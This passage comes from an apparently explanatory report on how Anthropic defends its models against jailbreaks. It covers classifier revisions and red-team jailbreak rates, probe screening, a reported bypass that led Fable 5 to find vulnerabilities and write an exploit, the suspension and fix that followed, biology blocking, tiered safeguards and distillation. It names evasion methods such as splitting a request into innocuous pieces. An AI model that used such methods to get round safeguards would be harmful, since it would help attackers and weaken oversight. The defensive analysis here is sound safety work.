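Anthropic also revises its classifiers when testers find weaknesses. An earlier version checked prompts and replies separately, and attackers could get past it by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or disguising the reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced it with one that checks the reply together with the prompt. Human testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The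 new rate is about half the old one, but it is uncertain because it is based on only two jailbreaks.

The final version screens every conversation with a probe on the main model's activations, which takes little compute. A second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier, examines only suspicious conversations. The system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original classifiers. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that produced fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

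Anthropic had to respond to a bypass soon after it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It restored access on 1 July.

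The response took more than two weeks, but attackers couldn't use the model in the meantime because it was suspended. The incident also wasn't much of a test of the high-stakes case, because Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. The company learned of the problem from outside researchers and has since started a programme for reporting jailbreaks. It has also drafted a severity scale based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. The rating can go up if no quick fix exists.

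On cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so the company aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone can use them at scale. It keeps data from these models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, so that it sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. It still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. Starting with a broad block and relaxing it is sensible when one answer could be enough to cause a catastrophe, since mistakes then mostly inconvenience legitimate users.

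According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November release offers one underlying model with different safeguards for different users. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. RMU's designers proposed something similar, but with an unlearned model for the public. Anthropic's shared model has to keep the dangerous abilities because Mythos users need them, so Fable's protection in these fields depends heavily on the safeguards around the model.

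Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, during training, Anthropic held back gains in skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Those skills stayed roughly at the level of Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic says related abilities such as coding didn't suffer. The limit applies to both versions, regardless of which classifiers are used with them.

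### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up most of these options. It can't see what people ask the copies they run on their own machines, so it may never learn of a new jailbreak. If it does, it can publish a corrected model, but anyone can keep using the old one. It also can't suspend access, as Anthropic did, while it works on a fix.

Rapid response can still protect services built on open models. For example, a bank that runs one for its customers can put a filter in front of it and update the filter daily. Le and colleagues tested their defence on open models. However, someone who downloads the same model can run it without the filter.

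Open models therefore depend most on hardening, even though brief fine-tuning can undo much of it. The effect of removing dangerous material before training has lasted longer in tests, but the developer has to remove it before knowing which attacks people will try. If neither method protects well enough against a particular danger, the developer can keep the weights private, but it can't take them back after publishing them.

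Keeping weights private doesn't fully contain a model's abilities either. Outsiders can distil a hosted model by training their own on its answers, and the copy can have many of the same abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic says this happens on an industrial scale. According to Help Net Security, the company reports that its techniques in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. Anthropic can't monitor or update the models trained on the data they still collect.
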